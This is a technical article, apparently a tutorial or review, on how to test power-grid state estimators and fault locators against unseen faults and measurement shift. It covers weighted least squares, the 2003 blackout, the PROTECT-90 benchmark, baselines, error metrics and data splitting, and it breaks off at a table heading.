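# Testing power-grid estimators on unseen faults and changed measurements: what held-out scenarios can and cannot establish

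## What grid estimators do, and how faults and instruments disturb them

An electric power grid connects generators to consumers through lines and transformers, which meet at points called buses. To run the grid safely, operators need to know the voltage at every bus and the power flow on every line, but their instruments measure only some of these quantities. A grid estimator is an algorithm that infers the missing quantities from the available measurements. Some grid estimators return the electrical condition of the whole network, while others return the type and location of a fault, such as a short circuit between a line and the ground. Control centres have used conventional estimators for decades. Newer learned estimators, usually neural networks, are trained to map measurements to answers using example data, most of it simulated.

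The voltage at a bus in an alternating-current grid is a sine wave with a magnitude and a phase angle, which measures how far the wave leads or lags the wave at a chosen reference bus. Engineers call this pair of numbers a phasor. The magnitudes and angles at all buses make up the state. Circuit laws determine every power flow from the state and the electrical properties of the lines. A grid of $N$ buses has a state of $2N-1$ numbers, because the angle at the reference bus is zero by definition.

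Most measurements still come from SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the older telemetry system, which collects voltage magnitudes, current magnitudes and power flows. *Roles of Dynamic State Estimation in Power System Modeling, Monitoring and Operation* (Zhao, Netto and colleagues, 2020) reports that SCADA values arrive every 2 to 10 seconds and share no common clock. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) reports time-stamped voltage and current phasors many times a second, typically 30 or more, but utilities have few of them. *Deep Neural Network-based State Estimator for Transmission System Considering Practical Implementation Challenges* (Varghese, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a utility in the eastern United States that had PMUs at 129 of its more than 1,400 buses, including 28 of the 52 buses at 500 kilovolts and 2 of the 144 at 69 kilovolts.

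### What the loss of an estimate cost in 2003

The blackout of August 14, 2003 hit parts of the midwestern and northeastern United States and Ontario. The affected area had an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of load, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability in part of that region, normally ran a state estimator every five minutes. The estimator's output fed a contingency analysis, a program that simulates the loss of important lines and generators and lists the overloads that would follow.

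At about 12:15 the estimator returned a solution that disagreed badly with the measurements, because MISO's network model still showed a 230-kilovolt line in service when it was out. An analyst corrected the line's status and had a good solution by 13:00, but he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he went to lunch without switching it back on. MISO discovered this at about 14:40. By then the 345-kilovolt Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio had touched a tree and tripped, but the model still showed it in service, so no state could fit both the measured flows and the model's equations. Staff resolved the mismatch only after telephoning the neighbouring operator at about 15:29. The estimator and the contingency analysis were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

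The Stuart–Atlanta outage had no significant effect on flows or voltages in northern Ohio, where the collapse started, but it disabled MISO's estimator. Without the estimator, MISO had no contingency analysis, so it could not determine that losing one more major line there would overload others, or warn anyone. Among the other failures, trees brought down lines in northern Ohio, and the alarm software of the local utility, FirstEnergy, had stopped without its operators noticing. The MISO episode is a useful example because the error was in the list of lines in service, not in the meters.

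### Fitting a state to the measurements

Write $z$ for the list of $m$ measurements and $x$ for the state, a list of $n$ numbers. The measurement model is

$$z = h(x) + e,$$

where $h$ computes from circuit laws what perfect instruments would read if the grid were in state $x$, and $e$ is the measurement error. A voltmeter's entry in $h$ is just the voltage magnitude at its bus. The entry of a power meter on a line combines the magnitudes and angles at both ends with the line's impedance. So $h$ belongs to one particular network: as *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) spells out, it depends on the network configuration (the set of lines and switches in service), on the line parameters and on where the sensors sit.

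The conventional estimator, weighted least squares (WLS), picks the state that minimises

$$J(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\left(z_i - h_i(x)\right)^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of instrument $i$'s error. Precise instruments therefore pull harder on the answer than rough ones. Because $h$ is nonlinear, the program starts from a guess, replaces $h$ by its tangent there, solves the resulting linear equations for a correction to $x$, and repeats until the corrections become negligible. With PMU phasors alone, and voltages written as real and imaginary parts, $h$ reduces to a matrix and one solve is enough. Cosovic, Kundacina and colleagues (2025), in *JuliaGrid*, an open-source estimation package, give both versions. All of this needs enough measurements to pin down a unique state. Where they fall short, operators add pseudo-measurements, for instance forecasts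 of load.

The residual is $r = z - h(\hat{x})$, where $\hat{x}$ is the estimated state. If the errors are Gaussian with the stated standard deviations, the minimum of $J$ is well approximated by a chi-squared distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom, so an unusually large value is a sign of bad data.

Suppose two voltmeters measure the same bus. Meter A reads 1.01 with $\sigma = 0.01$ and meter B reads 0.98 with $\sigma = 0.02$, in per-unit values (p.u.), where 1.0 is the nominal voltage. WLS gives 1.004, much closer to the more accurate meter's reading, and $J = 1.8$. With one degree of freedom, the 95% threshold is 3.84, so the readings pass the test. If B instead reads 0.90, the estimate falls to 0.988 and $J$ rises to 24.2, so the readings fail. To find the faulty meter, operators usually divide each residual by its own expected standard deviation, remove the measurement with the largest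 result, and run the fit again. Here both meters have the same score, 4.9, because a single spare measurement is enough to detect an error but not to identify which meter caused it.

More redundancy fixes that, but two other weaknesses remain. First, the residual only measures agreement with the network equations, so errors that agree with those equations go undetected. In the linear case, where $h(x) = Hx$, adding $Hc$ to the measurements moves the estimate by $c$ and leaves the residual unchanged. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) treats this as a general limit on detectors that judge consistency, including those that use a neural network's reconstruction error. Second, a large residual does not show whether the error is in $z$ or $h$. MISO had good readings and a wrong $h$, so a procedure that discards the worst-fitting measurement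 would have started by discarding correct data.

### Estimators that carry the past forward

WLS treats each batch of measurements afresh. A dynamic estimator also uses what it computed a moment earlier, and most dynamic estimators are variants of the Kalman filter, which alternates two steps. In the prediction step, a model of how the grid evolves turns the last estimate into a forecast $\tilde{x}_k$. In the correction step, the filter compares the new measurements with that forecast:

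$$\nu_k = z_k - h(\tilde{x}_k), \qquad \hat{x}_k = \tilde{x}_k + K_k \nu_k .$$

The difference $\nu_k$ is called the innovation. The gain $K_k$ determines how far the innovation moves the estimate, and it is larger when the forecast is more uncertain relative to the measurements.

The simplest use of this filter tracks the same bus voltages as WLS and assumes their dynamics are negligible from one step to the next. *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) is an example. Full dynamic estimation covers quantities inside the machines, such as the angle and speed of a generator's rotor, which are not part of the state defined above. The filter then needs differential equations for generators and their controllers, whereas WLS represents each generator only by the power it injects. Zhao and colleagues point out that these equations introduce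 their own errors, from wrong parameters and inputs or from a model whose structure does not fit the real dynamics. At the time of their 2020 review, several vendors sold static estimators, but none sold a dynamic one.

### Estimators that learn the mapping

A learned estimator uses a function that has been trained to map example measurements to the right answers. In operation, a single pass through the function gives the result, with no fitting step.

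WLS on PMU data alone fails when PMUs cover only the highest voltages, because many states fit the readings equally well. Varghese and colleagues instead trained a neural network to approximate $E[x \mid z]$, the average of the possible states weighted by their probability given the readings. To make training data, they fitted probability distributions to historical power injections from SCADA, drew many random samples, and solved the grid's network equations for each one. The inputs were the phasors at PMU buses with noise added, and the targets were the voltages at all buses. The missing information about low-voltage buses therefore comes from the load patterns in the training set.

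Such a network doesn't produce a residual with its estimate, so it needs another form of protection against bad data. Varghese and colleagues check each input against its mean and variance in the training data, and replace a suspicious value with the corresponding one from the most similar training example. This check could mistake a genuine but unusual grid condition for bad data, because such a condition also lies far from the training mean, so they add a separate filter for extreme scenarios.

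For faults, the estimator outputs a label. Afonin and Chertkov (2021), in *Which Neural Network to Choose for Post-Fault Localization, Dynamic State Estimation*, trained several models to identify the affected line among 87 in a standard 68-bus test system, using the change in voltage at the buses with PMUs. With PMUs at 5% of buses (three or four buses), linear regression scored 0.50 and the best neural network 0.67, compared with about 0.01 for blind guessing. Results varied greatly with the placement of the PMUs. The simulation represents a fault by removing the line and letting the grid settle, so the models learned the lasting voltage pattern of a missing line and had no data on the short circuit itself.

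Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Machine Learning*, surveyed nearly 800 papers on learned methods that take the grid's network graph as an input. They name robustness guarantees under topology errors, bad data and distribution shifts as the main open challenge for state estimation, and the scarcity of labelled real faults as a key limitation for fault diagnosis. Pei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Generative Model-Aided Power System Dynamic State Estimation and Reconstruction*, write that learned dynamic estimators need no machine parameters, so errors in those parameters do not affect them, but that an estimator trained under certain conditions may fail badly under others.

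### Short circuits and the instruments that record them

Transmission lines carry three phases, A, B and C, on separate conductors. A short circuit can join one phase to ground (the most common type), two phases to each other, two phases to ground, or all three phases. Classifying faults by the specific phases involved gives ten classes, or eleven if three-phase faults with and without ground count separately. Only the three-phase types leave the phases balanced. Many state estimators assume a balanced grid and keep one phasor per bus, which hides much of what distinguishes the other types.

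Faults of the same type still differ widely in resistance and location. The resistance of the fault path ranges from near zero for a clean metallic contact to hundreds of ohms through a tree or dry soil, and higher resistance makes the disturbance smaller. Location matters because the impedance between the fault and each instrument determines how much of the voltage dip reaches that instrument.

Protective relays and circuit breakers typically clear a transmission-line fault in three to six cycles, which is 50 to 100 milliseconds at 60 hertz. A PMU reporting 30 times a second delivers between one and three phasors in that time, and a SCADA scan will usually miss the fault. A fault that clears after a fraction of a second, by itself or by switching, is called transient. If breakers clear it, the line is out afterwards, perhaps until they reclose. During one event, $h$ can therefore take three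 forms: one for the intact network, one for the network with a fault path in it, and one for the network without the line.

Measurements reach the estimator through a chain of devices. Instrument transformers scale kilovolts and kiloamperes down to values that electronics can handle. Cables carry these signals to the PMU, which filters and digitises the waveform, fits a phasor to a window of one or more cycles, and time-stamps it using a satellite clock. Communication links carry the phasors to a concentrator, which aligns them by time stamp and sends them to the estimator. Every stage can distort the result, and the fault itself causes some of the distortion. A large fault current can saturate a current transformer, and a phasor window that spans the start of the fault mixes the waveforms from before and after it, giving a phasor that represents neither state.

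### One circuit, worked through

Take a source of 1.0 p.u. that feeds an unloaded bus through a reactance of $j0.1$ p.u. With no load there is no current, hence no voltage drop, and the bus sits at 1.0. Now connect the bus to ground through a fault resistance $R$. The two impedances divide the voltage:

$$V = \frac{R}{R + j0.1}, \qquad |V| = \frac{R}{\sqrt{R^2 + 0.1^2}} .$$

| Fault resistance (p.u.) | Voltage magnitude (p.u.) | Voltage angle | Current from source (p.u.) |
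|---|---|---|---|
| no fault | 1.00 | 0° | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | −11° | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | −45° | 7.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | −84° | 9.95 |

On a 138-kilovolt grid with the usual 100-megavolt-ampere base, 0.5 p.u. is about 95 ohms and 0.01 p.u. about 2 ohms.

The normal network equations omit the fault path, so they predict 1.0 in every row. With only a voltmeter with $\sigma = 0.01$, the voltage differs from the prediction by 90 standard deviations in the severe fault and by 2 in the mild one, which is hard to tell from noise. A PMU would easily detect the mild fault, because it would measure an angle of −11° and a current of almost 2 p.u., both far from zero. How hard a fault is to detect therefore depends on the instruments as much as on the fault.

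It also depends on what the estimator assumes. The mild fault draws 1.92 p.u. of power, the same as a resistive load of that size. If WLS had to estimate the load at the bus, it would report a healthy, heavily loaded bus with a residual of zero, however accurate the PMU. The reading is evidence of a fault only if we already know that no customer draws power there.

A Kalman filter goes wrong in another way. If it forecasts a voltage of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and an equally precise meter reads 0.10, the gain is one half and the filter returns 0.55, a voltage the bus never had. The innovation, which is the difference between the reading and the forecast, is more than sixty times its expected size, so it is easy to build an alarm, but the estimate at that instant is useless.

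### Three ways conditions can change

Suppose a learned estimator has to infer the fault resistance in this circuit from the voltage magnitude alone. Its training data covered resistances up to 0.1 p.u., and therefore voltages up to 0.71. After training, the meter reads 0.98.

The reading may come from a fault of 0.5 p.u. in the same circuit. The input is unlike the training data, but the physics is the same, so the formula that held in training, $R = 0.1\,|V| / \sqrt{1-|V|^2}$, still gives the right answer. A model that learned this formula will estimate $R$ correctly, while one that fitted a curve to the training range may not, and their training results would not distinguish the two.

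The relation between input and answer may instead have changed. If one of two parallel lines goes out of service, the reactance rises to $j0.2$, and a fault that leaves a voltage of 0.98 p.u. now has a resistance of 1.0 p.u., twice as much as before. A model that had learned the old formula exactly would estimate half the true resistance, and more data from the old network would not help. MISO's estimator had this problem in 2003. Varghese and colleagues give the changed relation as the reason their model performs worse after a topology change, and they retrain it on data from the new topology each time.

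These two cases are less distinct than they appear in the circuit. Where the measurements do not determine the state, the best estimate $E[x \mid z]$ depends on how common each state is as well as on $h$. If customers on the unmetered 69-kilovolt buses change how they use electricity, the same PMU readings begin to correspond to different low-voltage states, even though no line or switch has changed. A new load pattern can therefore count as a changed relation for an estimator with few instruments.

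The remaining possibility is that there is no fault. The bus is at 1.0, but the voltage transformer has begun to read 2% low. This is a measurement shift, a change in how the grid is measured while the grid behaves as before. The term comes from a machine-learning paper about images, *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, by Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021). They describe it as "characterized by a change in measurement system", typically as when a medical model moves to a hospital with a different scanner. They write an observation as $X = m_E(L)$, where $L$ is the underlying reality and the mapping $m_E$ depends on the environment $E$. A shift counts as a measurement shift if restoring the features that the model used before is enough to restore its performance. They contrast this with concept shift, where the features that define a class have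 changed, as when "desk chair" covers different objects in two collections of pictures.

For the grid, $L$ is the state together with any fault, and the measurement model splits into two parts, $z = g(h(x)) + e$, where $g$ is the measuring chain. A line outage changes $h$, while a measurement shift changes $g$ or the distribution of $e$. The original definition of measurement shift is narrower than a grid engineer would want, because it requires that the old features be recoverable. Dividing by 0.98 corrects the voltage transformer's reading, but no processing can recover a dead channel unless other instruments carry the same information. A control room will encounter both kinds of measurement change, so for grids the term should also cover missing channels.

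## Stating the claim, the comparison and the measure of success

A held-out test can confirm or refute a claim only if the claim is specific enough for some result to contradict it. A testable claim states the task, the declared operating range, the available measurements, the time allowed for a decision, the tolerated error, and the consequence of exceeding it. The operating range lists the grid conditions, faults and measurement qualities for which the tester claims performance. "The model is robust to unseen faults" is too vague to test. The tester should write all of this down before dividing the data into training and test sets, because the operating range determines how to divide the data, and a tester who picks the error measure after seeing the results can usually find one that looks good.

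Grid operators already set tolerances for conventional estimators. For example, the *State Estimator Standards* (2014) of ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, require the estimator to converge in 97% of runs each month. They also require estimated and measured power flows on the equipment behind most of the grid's congestion costs to differ by less than 3% of the emergency rating in at least 95% of samples. The *State Estimator and Telemetry Standards* (2017) also require the estimated voltage at 20 important stations to be within 2% of the measured voltage in 95% of a month's samples. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2021) records a committee's unanimous vote to recommend moving such standards into the main rulebook.

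These tolerances are specific enough that an estimator could fail to meet them, but they would not work for a test on faults. They apply to the difference between the estimate and telemetry, because nobody knows the true state of a real grid. In a simulation the true state is known, so the estimate can be compared with it directly. The tolerances also allow the estimator to be wrong for too long. Five percent of a 30-day month is 36 hours, while a hundred faults of 100 milliseconds each last ten seconds in total, so an estimator could be wrong during every fault and still pass.

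### One claim in full

This example is for a fault locator, a grid estimator that works out where on a line a short circuit occurred. After a transient fault, the line may be back in service with no obvious sign of trouble, so a repair crew depends on the estimate to find the cause, such as a cracked insulator or overgrown tree. The network and most of the ranges come from *PROTECT-90* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026), which used them for a public dataset of simulated faults. The measurement errors, time limits and tolerance are illustrative.

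> The estimator gives the distance from a fixed end of the faulted line to the fault after a single short circuit on a 90-kilovolt network. The network has three buses joined by two pairs of parallel lines. The claim covers all ten fault types at any point on a line, with fault resistances from 0.1 to 10 ohms. It also covers lines of 10 to 60 kilometres, loads of 20 to 50 megawatts, neighbouring grids that can feed 90 to 1,000 megavolt-amperes into a short circuit, and one or both lines of each pair in service. The estimator receives the three phase voltages and currents at both ends of the faulted line 6,400 times a second. Magnitude errors are at most 1%, and the clocks agree to within 10 microseconds. The estimator must decline to answer if a channel is missing. It uses no data from later than 50 milliseconds after the fault begins, and it answers within one minute. On each of the four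 lines, the error is at most 2 kilometres in at least 95% of faults. A larger error sends the crew to the wrong stretch of line, leaving the cause in place until it produces another fault.

The claim covers fault resistances only up to 10 ohms, so a utility worried mainly about trees would need a wider range. The estimator gets at most 50 milliseconds of data because circuit breakers can end a fault after three cycles, or 60 milliseconds on a 50-hertz grid. This limit doesn't apply to computing time, since the crew can wait a minute for the answer.

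The tolerance is in kilometres because the crew has to walk that distance. Researchers usually report location error as a percentage of line length, but a 10% error is 1 kilometre on the shortest line here and 6 kilometres on the longest. PROTECT-90 records ideal voltages and currents, so a tester would have to add the instrument and clock errors before using it to test this claim.

A claim for a state estimator has the same form. For example, it might be that the estimated voltage magnitude is within 0.02 p.u. of the true value at every bus, in 95% of faults, from one cycle after the fault begins until it clears.

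### The seven-step framework and its case study

Published studies often omit information that such a claim would include. In an earlier review of 119 studies of machine learning in grid protection, Oelhaf and others found that 52.1% did not give the sampling frequency and only 1.7% released code or models. In response, *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven steps that a study should document before anyone interprets its scores, and applies them to PROTECT-90 as a case study.

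| Step | What the study must state | Choice in the case study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Protection objective | The task and the predicted output | Fault type, and fault position on the line |
| 2. Physical system | Network, operating range, faults, source of the data | 9,022 simulated faults on one 90 kV network |
| 3. Measurements | Quantities, places, synchronisation, extra inputs | Phase voltages and currents at eight relay locations, free of error |
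| 4. Timing | Reference time, window length, step between windows | 20 ms windows every 5 ms, within 80 ms of the fault's start |
| 5. Targets and valid samples | Labels, and rules for excluding samples | Eleven classes for type; for position, only windows that contain the fault's start |
| 6. Training and validation | How the data are split, and what counts as independent | Five-fold cross-validation, with each event's windows in one fold |
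| 7. Outputs | Error measures, breakdowns, robustness, running time | Macro-F1, mean absolute error (MAE), breakdowns by fault type and position |

The eight relay locations are the two ends of each of the four lines. The case study also includes a test on withheld fault resistances and tests with noise, current-transformer saturation and timing errors. *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues, 2025) covers missing sensor data.

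Steps 4 and 5 change what the scores mean. Oelhaf and colleagues cut each event to 80 milliseconds on either side of the fault's start. They took the exact start time from the simulation, whereas a relay in service would have to detect it. This leaves 29 windows per event. The three in which the fault begins are labelled with its type. The other 26 are labelled "no onset", even if the fault is already under way, so that label does not mean that the grid is healthy. The classifier therefore has to recognise a fault's beginning and name its type.

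The time allowed for a decision also needs to be defined carefully. The study's main neural network classifies a window in about 7 microseconds, but the window first takes 20 milliseconds to fill, and the measured time excludes communication between relays.

None of the framework's seven steps requires specifying how much error is acceptable. Oelhaf and colleagues leave acceptance criteria to the utility or manufacturer that adopts the framework, and advise setting them together with the test conditions. The case study can therefore report how large the location error is, but not whether it is small enough for a particular use.

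### The reference results

The study scores fault type by macro-F1. For each class, precision $P$ is the share of the model's answers of that class that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of that class's windows that the model finds. The class's F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the eleven F1 scores, so a rare fault type counts as much as the common "no onset" class.

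Accuracy, the share of all windows classified correctly, would be a poor measure here because 89.7% of the windows are "no onset". A program that always answers "no onset" is 89.7% accurate but never recognises a fault. Its precision on that class is 0.897 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.945. Its F1 is zero on each of the other ten classes, so its macro-F1 is 0.945/11, or about 0.09.

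Location also has a constant answer, which is to always guess the midpoint of the line. Fault positions in PROTECT-90 are spread almost evenly along the lines, and on an evenly covered line this guess has an average error of 25% of the line's length. The table compares both constant answers with the reported results for 20-millisecond windows and all eight relay locations.

| Method | Fault type (macro-F1) | Location (MAE, % of line length) |
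|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.999 | 9.65 |
| Multilayer perceptron (MLP) | 0.991 | 10.20 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.799 | 20.10 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.745 | 14.78 |
| Ridge (linear) | 0.095 | 26.12 |
| Constant answer | 0.09 | about 25 |

The study's reference model is an MLP, a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. It classifies fault types almost perfectly, but its location error of 10.2% is only 60% lower than the error from always guessing the midpoint. The linear model learned almost nothing on either task, which is hard to see from its location error without comparing it to that same midpoint guess.

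With fewer relays, the MLP also locates faults only slightly better than guessing. Its location error rises to 19.7% on average with the two relays of one line and to 22.2% with a single relay. It still identifies the fault type well, with a macro-F1 near 0.99.

### The comparison with conventional locators

Oelhaf and colleagues also ran two conventional fault locators on the same events. The two-ended locator uses synchronised phasors from both ends of the faulted line. Let $V_1, I_1$ and $V_2, I_2$ be the voltages and the currents flowing into the line at its two ends, $z$ the line's impedance per kilometre and $\ell$ its length. In the simplest version, which ignores the line's capacitance, the voltage at the fault, $d$ kilometres from end 1, must come out the same from either side:

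$$V_1 - z d I_1 = V_2 - z(\ell - d) I_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{V_1 - V_2 + z \ell I_2}{z\,(I_1 + I_2)} .$$

The fault resistance drops out, so the locator doesn't need to know it. A one-ended locator has only $V_1$ and $I_1$, and

$$V_1 = z d I_1 + R\,(I_1 + I_2),$$

where $R$ is the fault resistance and $I_2$ is unknown. It uses the reactive part of $V_1/I_1$ to estimate the distance, which is exact only if the current through the fault is in phase with the current at end 1.

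The table gives the location errors as percentages of line length. Each conventional method has two results. The "per window" result uses the same windows as the learned models, and the "settled" result uses one estimate per fault after the currents have steadied.

| Method and measurements | 20 ms | 50 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Two-ended locator, settled | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Two-ended locator, per window | 5.42 | 3.62 |
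| MLP, all eight relay locations | 10.20 | 9.92 |
| MLP, both ends of one line | 19.65 | 19.62 |
| One-ended locator, settled | 41.9 | 10.9 |
| One-ended locator, per window | 156.2 | 77.1 |
| MLP, one relay location | 22.22 | 22.17 |

The two-ended locator beats the MLP by a wide margin even when the MLP has four times as many measurement points. But the comparison is unequal, because for every fault both conventional locators received the exact length and impedances of the line, which line was faulted, and the fault type. The MLP received only waveforms, from lines whose length varied between 10 and 60 kilometres. A utility knows roughly how long its lines are but doesn't know their impedances exactly, so the locators' advantage is only partly realistic. Two further runs would help separate the effect of the method from that of the information: one giving the MLP line data and fault type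 as extra inputs, and one giving the two-ended locator impedances that are wrong by a few percent.

The choice of valid samples matters almost as much. Each window scored for location contains the start of the fault, so the phasor from a 20-millisecond (one-cycle) window mixes the signals from before and after the fault began. The conventional one-ended locator then places the fault far outside the line, with an average error of 156%. Scoring it only on windows chosen to suit neural networks would have made it look useless.

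In *Controlled Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2025) found that the best models' error stayed near 10% for every window length from 10 to 50 milliseconds. They suggest that parallel lines and power fed in at intermediate buses make the waveforms ambiguous. But a conventional method reached an error of 1.57% on the same simulated faults, using measurements from two of the eight relay locations and the line data. The 10% error therefore reflects what the models received and learned rather than a limit set by the grid.

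### Which baselines a test needs

Papers on learned estimators often state their results as a percentage improvement over another neural network. *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Falas, Asprou and colleagues, 2025) reports up to about 83% higher accuracy than conventional machine-learning models on unseen parts of the training dataset, and about 65% better performance on new datasets. Its network is physics-informed, meaning that training penalises answers that violate circuit laws.

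If "83% higher accuracy" means 83% less error, the new error is 0.17 times the old one. Suppose the tolerance is 0.02 p.u., similar to ERCOT's 2% for voltages. The new model meets it only if the old model's error was below 0.118 p.u. An old error of 0.30 p.u. would fall to 0.051 p.u., which is still two and a half times the tolerance. "Up to" also means that the figure comes from the most favourable of several comparisons.

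A relative figure also depends on how much effort went into the other model. In the case study, the MLP falls short of a perfect macro-F1 by 0.009 and the boosted trees by 0.255, which could be reported as a 96% improvement. But when Oelhaf and colleagues varied the trees' settings one at a time, changing the minimum number of samples per leaf raised the trees' score from 0.745 to 0.967, which removes most of the gap.

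The simplest useful baseline is a constant answer, such as the most common class or the training average. For a state estimator during a fault, the equivalent is to keep reporting the voltages from just before the fault. A model that barely beats this baseline has learned little, even if its score is high. The next baseline is a simple learned model, such as linear regression. *Accurate Data-Based State Estimation from Power Loads Inference in Electric Power Grids* (2026) reports that linear regression succeeds at state estimation on large transmission grids, by inferring the loads and then solving for the flows. Linear models failed completely on fault types in the case study, so a tester has to run one to find out whether it works for the task at hand.

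The essential baseline is the conventional method that the new estimator would replace or support, with its settings chosen on the training data. Even a crude baseline can be informative. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark with four grids, compared learned fault detectors with an overcurrent threshold, which signals a fault when the largest phase current exceeds a fixed value. It scored both by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fault windows detected and the share of other windows correctly passed. Under changed operating and fault conditions on one grid, the threshold scored 0.916, while the selected learned model scored 0.499 because it now classified almost every window as a fault. The threshold's score shows that the test was not extremely difficult, which could not be known from the learned model's score alone.

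The conventional baseline for state estimation is weighted least squares, with a procedure for rejecting bad data if the test includes any. *Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) adds an estimator that minimises absolute residuals, which makes it less sensitive to outliers. The paper gives every method the same noisy and incomplete measurements. *State Estimation as In-context Tabular Prediction* (2026) compares its model with both classical and learned estimators under lost measurements, bad data and topology changes.

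Even with identical measurements, the estimators have different information, because WLS also needs a network model. In *Mycelium* (2026), WLS receives the exact network, switch positions, transformer settings and noise levels from the simulator, so the paper calls it an "oracle-assisted reference". It performs well on several industrial and rural networks but never converges on an urban one. A fair test would also run WLS with the kinds of errors found in real network models, such as the wrong line status that disabled MISO's estimator in 2003.

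Testers should decide in advance how to treat cases where a method gives no answer. *GENCO* (2026), a learned solver for several grid calculations, limits its main comparison to cases where WLS has enough measurements for a unique solution, and shows the non-converging cases separately. This is a reasonable way to compare accuracy, but the main comparison then excludes the cases where a learned estimator might be most useful. Testers should report the share of unanswered cases for every method, and also score all cases using a stated fallback, such as the last good estimate.

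### Error measures that show failures

An average over all samples can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose that an estimator's voltage error is 0.10 p.u. during a fault and 0.002 p.u. otherwise, and that 5% of the test samples fall within faults. The average error is

$$0.05 \times 0.10 + 0.95 \times 0.002 = 0.0069 .$$

A second estimator with an error of 0.007 at all times has a slightly worse average, although it is 14 times more accurate during faults. The ranking also depends on how much quiet time the tester included, since a longer recording before each fault lowers the first estimator's average without making the estimator more accurate. Testers should therefore report errors during faults separately.

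Balanced accuracy avoids that problem but still combines missed faults and false alarms into one score. A detector that misses a quarter of all fault windows and never raises a false alarm scores 0.875. Oelhaf and colleagues report in *EvEMTBench* that the selected detectors scored between about 0.83 and 0.95 under familiar conditions, yet missed 19 to 26% of the windows with an active fault on two of the four grids. A test should report the two error rates separately because a missed fault can damage equipment, while a false alarm can disconnect customers unnecessarily.

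False-alarm rates depend on what the test contains. The case study's MLP wrongly reported a fault in 3 of 117,286 pre-fault windows, or 0.0026%. However, the dataset has no switching operations, motor starts or other harmless disturbances that resemble faults, and Oelhaf and colleagues warn against reading the figure as a probability of false trips.

Performance also varies by relay location. With one location as input, the boosted trees had an average macro-F1 of 0.734 over the eight locations, but 0.629 at the worst. The worst score matters to a utility that installs the model at all eight. *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (2026) trains models at one relay and tests them at another. It shows that the types of error may change substantially while the overall score hardly changes, which is another reason to break results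 down by location.

The MLP's location error in the case study averaged 9.1% on the best line and 11.1% on the worst. The error was smallest near the middle of a line and grew toward the ends, and the largest errors grew even faster. This pattern would be expected if the model's estimates shifted toward the middle of the line when they were uncertain. Large errors near the ends are a problem for protection because a relay has to distinguish a fault near the far end of its own line from one just beyond it.

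For a state estimator, all of this suggests scoring each fault by its largest error:

$$E_k = \max_b \, \max_{t \in T_k} \left| \hat{V}_b(t) - V_b(t) \right| ,$$

where $b$ runs over the buses, $V_b$ and $\hat{V}_b$ are the true and estimated voltage magnitudes, and $T_k$ is the period of fault $k$ that the claim covers. That period should start only when a full measurement window has passed since the fault began, to leave out the mixed phasors. The tester then takes the 95th percentile of $E_k$ over the faults on each line and of each type, and reports the worst of these values next to the overall one. For a locator, $E_k$ is simply the distance error in kilometres.

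The claim about the repair crew shows why the percentile is necessary. The claim allows 5% of errors to exceed 2 kilometres. On a 60-kilometre line, an estimator that meets the claim and keeps its estimates on the line has an average error of at most $0.95 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 60 = 4.9$ kilometres. The MLP's average error of 10.2% would be 6.1 kilometres on such a line, so it fails the claim if its percentage error is the same on long lines as on short ones. The two-ended locator's 1.57% would be 0.94 kilometres, which is compatible with the claim but doesn't establish it, because as many as 47% of the errors could still exceed 2 kilometres.

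## Splitting the records so that test events are new to the model

A utility wants to know how an estimator will handle future faults. Test faults can stand in for these only if no information about them reaches the model during training or selection. In fault studies, such leakage often comes from how researchers split their data.

Most learned fault estimators take short windows of measurements, and each event supplies many windows. If a window holds $L$ samples and the next one starts $s$ samples later, the two share a fraction $(L-s)/L$ of their samples. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) reports this fraction next to every score from a random split. The 20-millisecond windows in the PROTECT-90 case study start 5 milliseconds apart, so neighbours overlap by 75%. The 50-millisecond windows of *EvEMTBench* overlap by 90%. Both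 studies keep all windows of an event on the same side of the split. Shuffling the windows instead would put near-copies of most test windows into the training set, and the model could score well by returning the near-copies' labels.

Spacing the windows so that they don't overlap removes the near-copies, but windows from one event still share its load, fault resistance and position on the line. If every window of an event has the label "phase A to ground", a model that recognises the event by its load current can return the right label without having learned what a phase A fault looks like. This shortcut works best for fault type and location, which stay constant throughout the event. It is less useful for fault detection, because the same event contains windows with and without a fault.

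The remedy is to keep all records that share such circumstances in the same part of the split. Oelhaf and colleagues ask every study to name its unit of independence, the group that a split must not divide, whether that is an event, a line, a feeder or a recording. The right unit depends on the claim. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of 128 widely used time-series datasets, illustrates this with recordings of people. A model meant to classify strangers' hand movements needs test subjects who are absent from training, whereas a model meant to identify known people needs new recordings of the same people. Similarly, a fault locator that will serve only four known lines can have those lines in both the training and test sets, but the same split would be leakage if the vendor claimed that the locator works on any line.

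### What each split withholds

The table lists the usual splits, starting with the one that withholds least.

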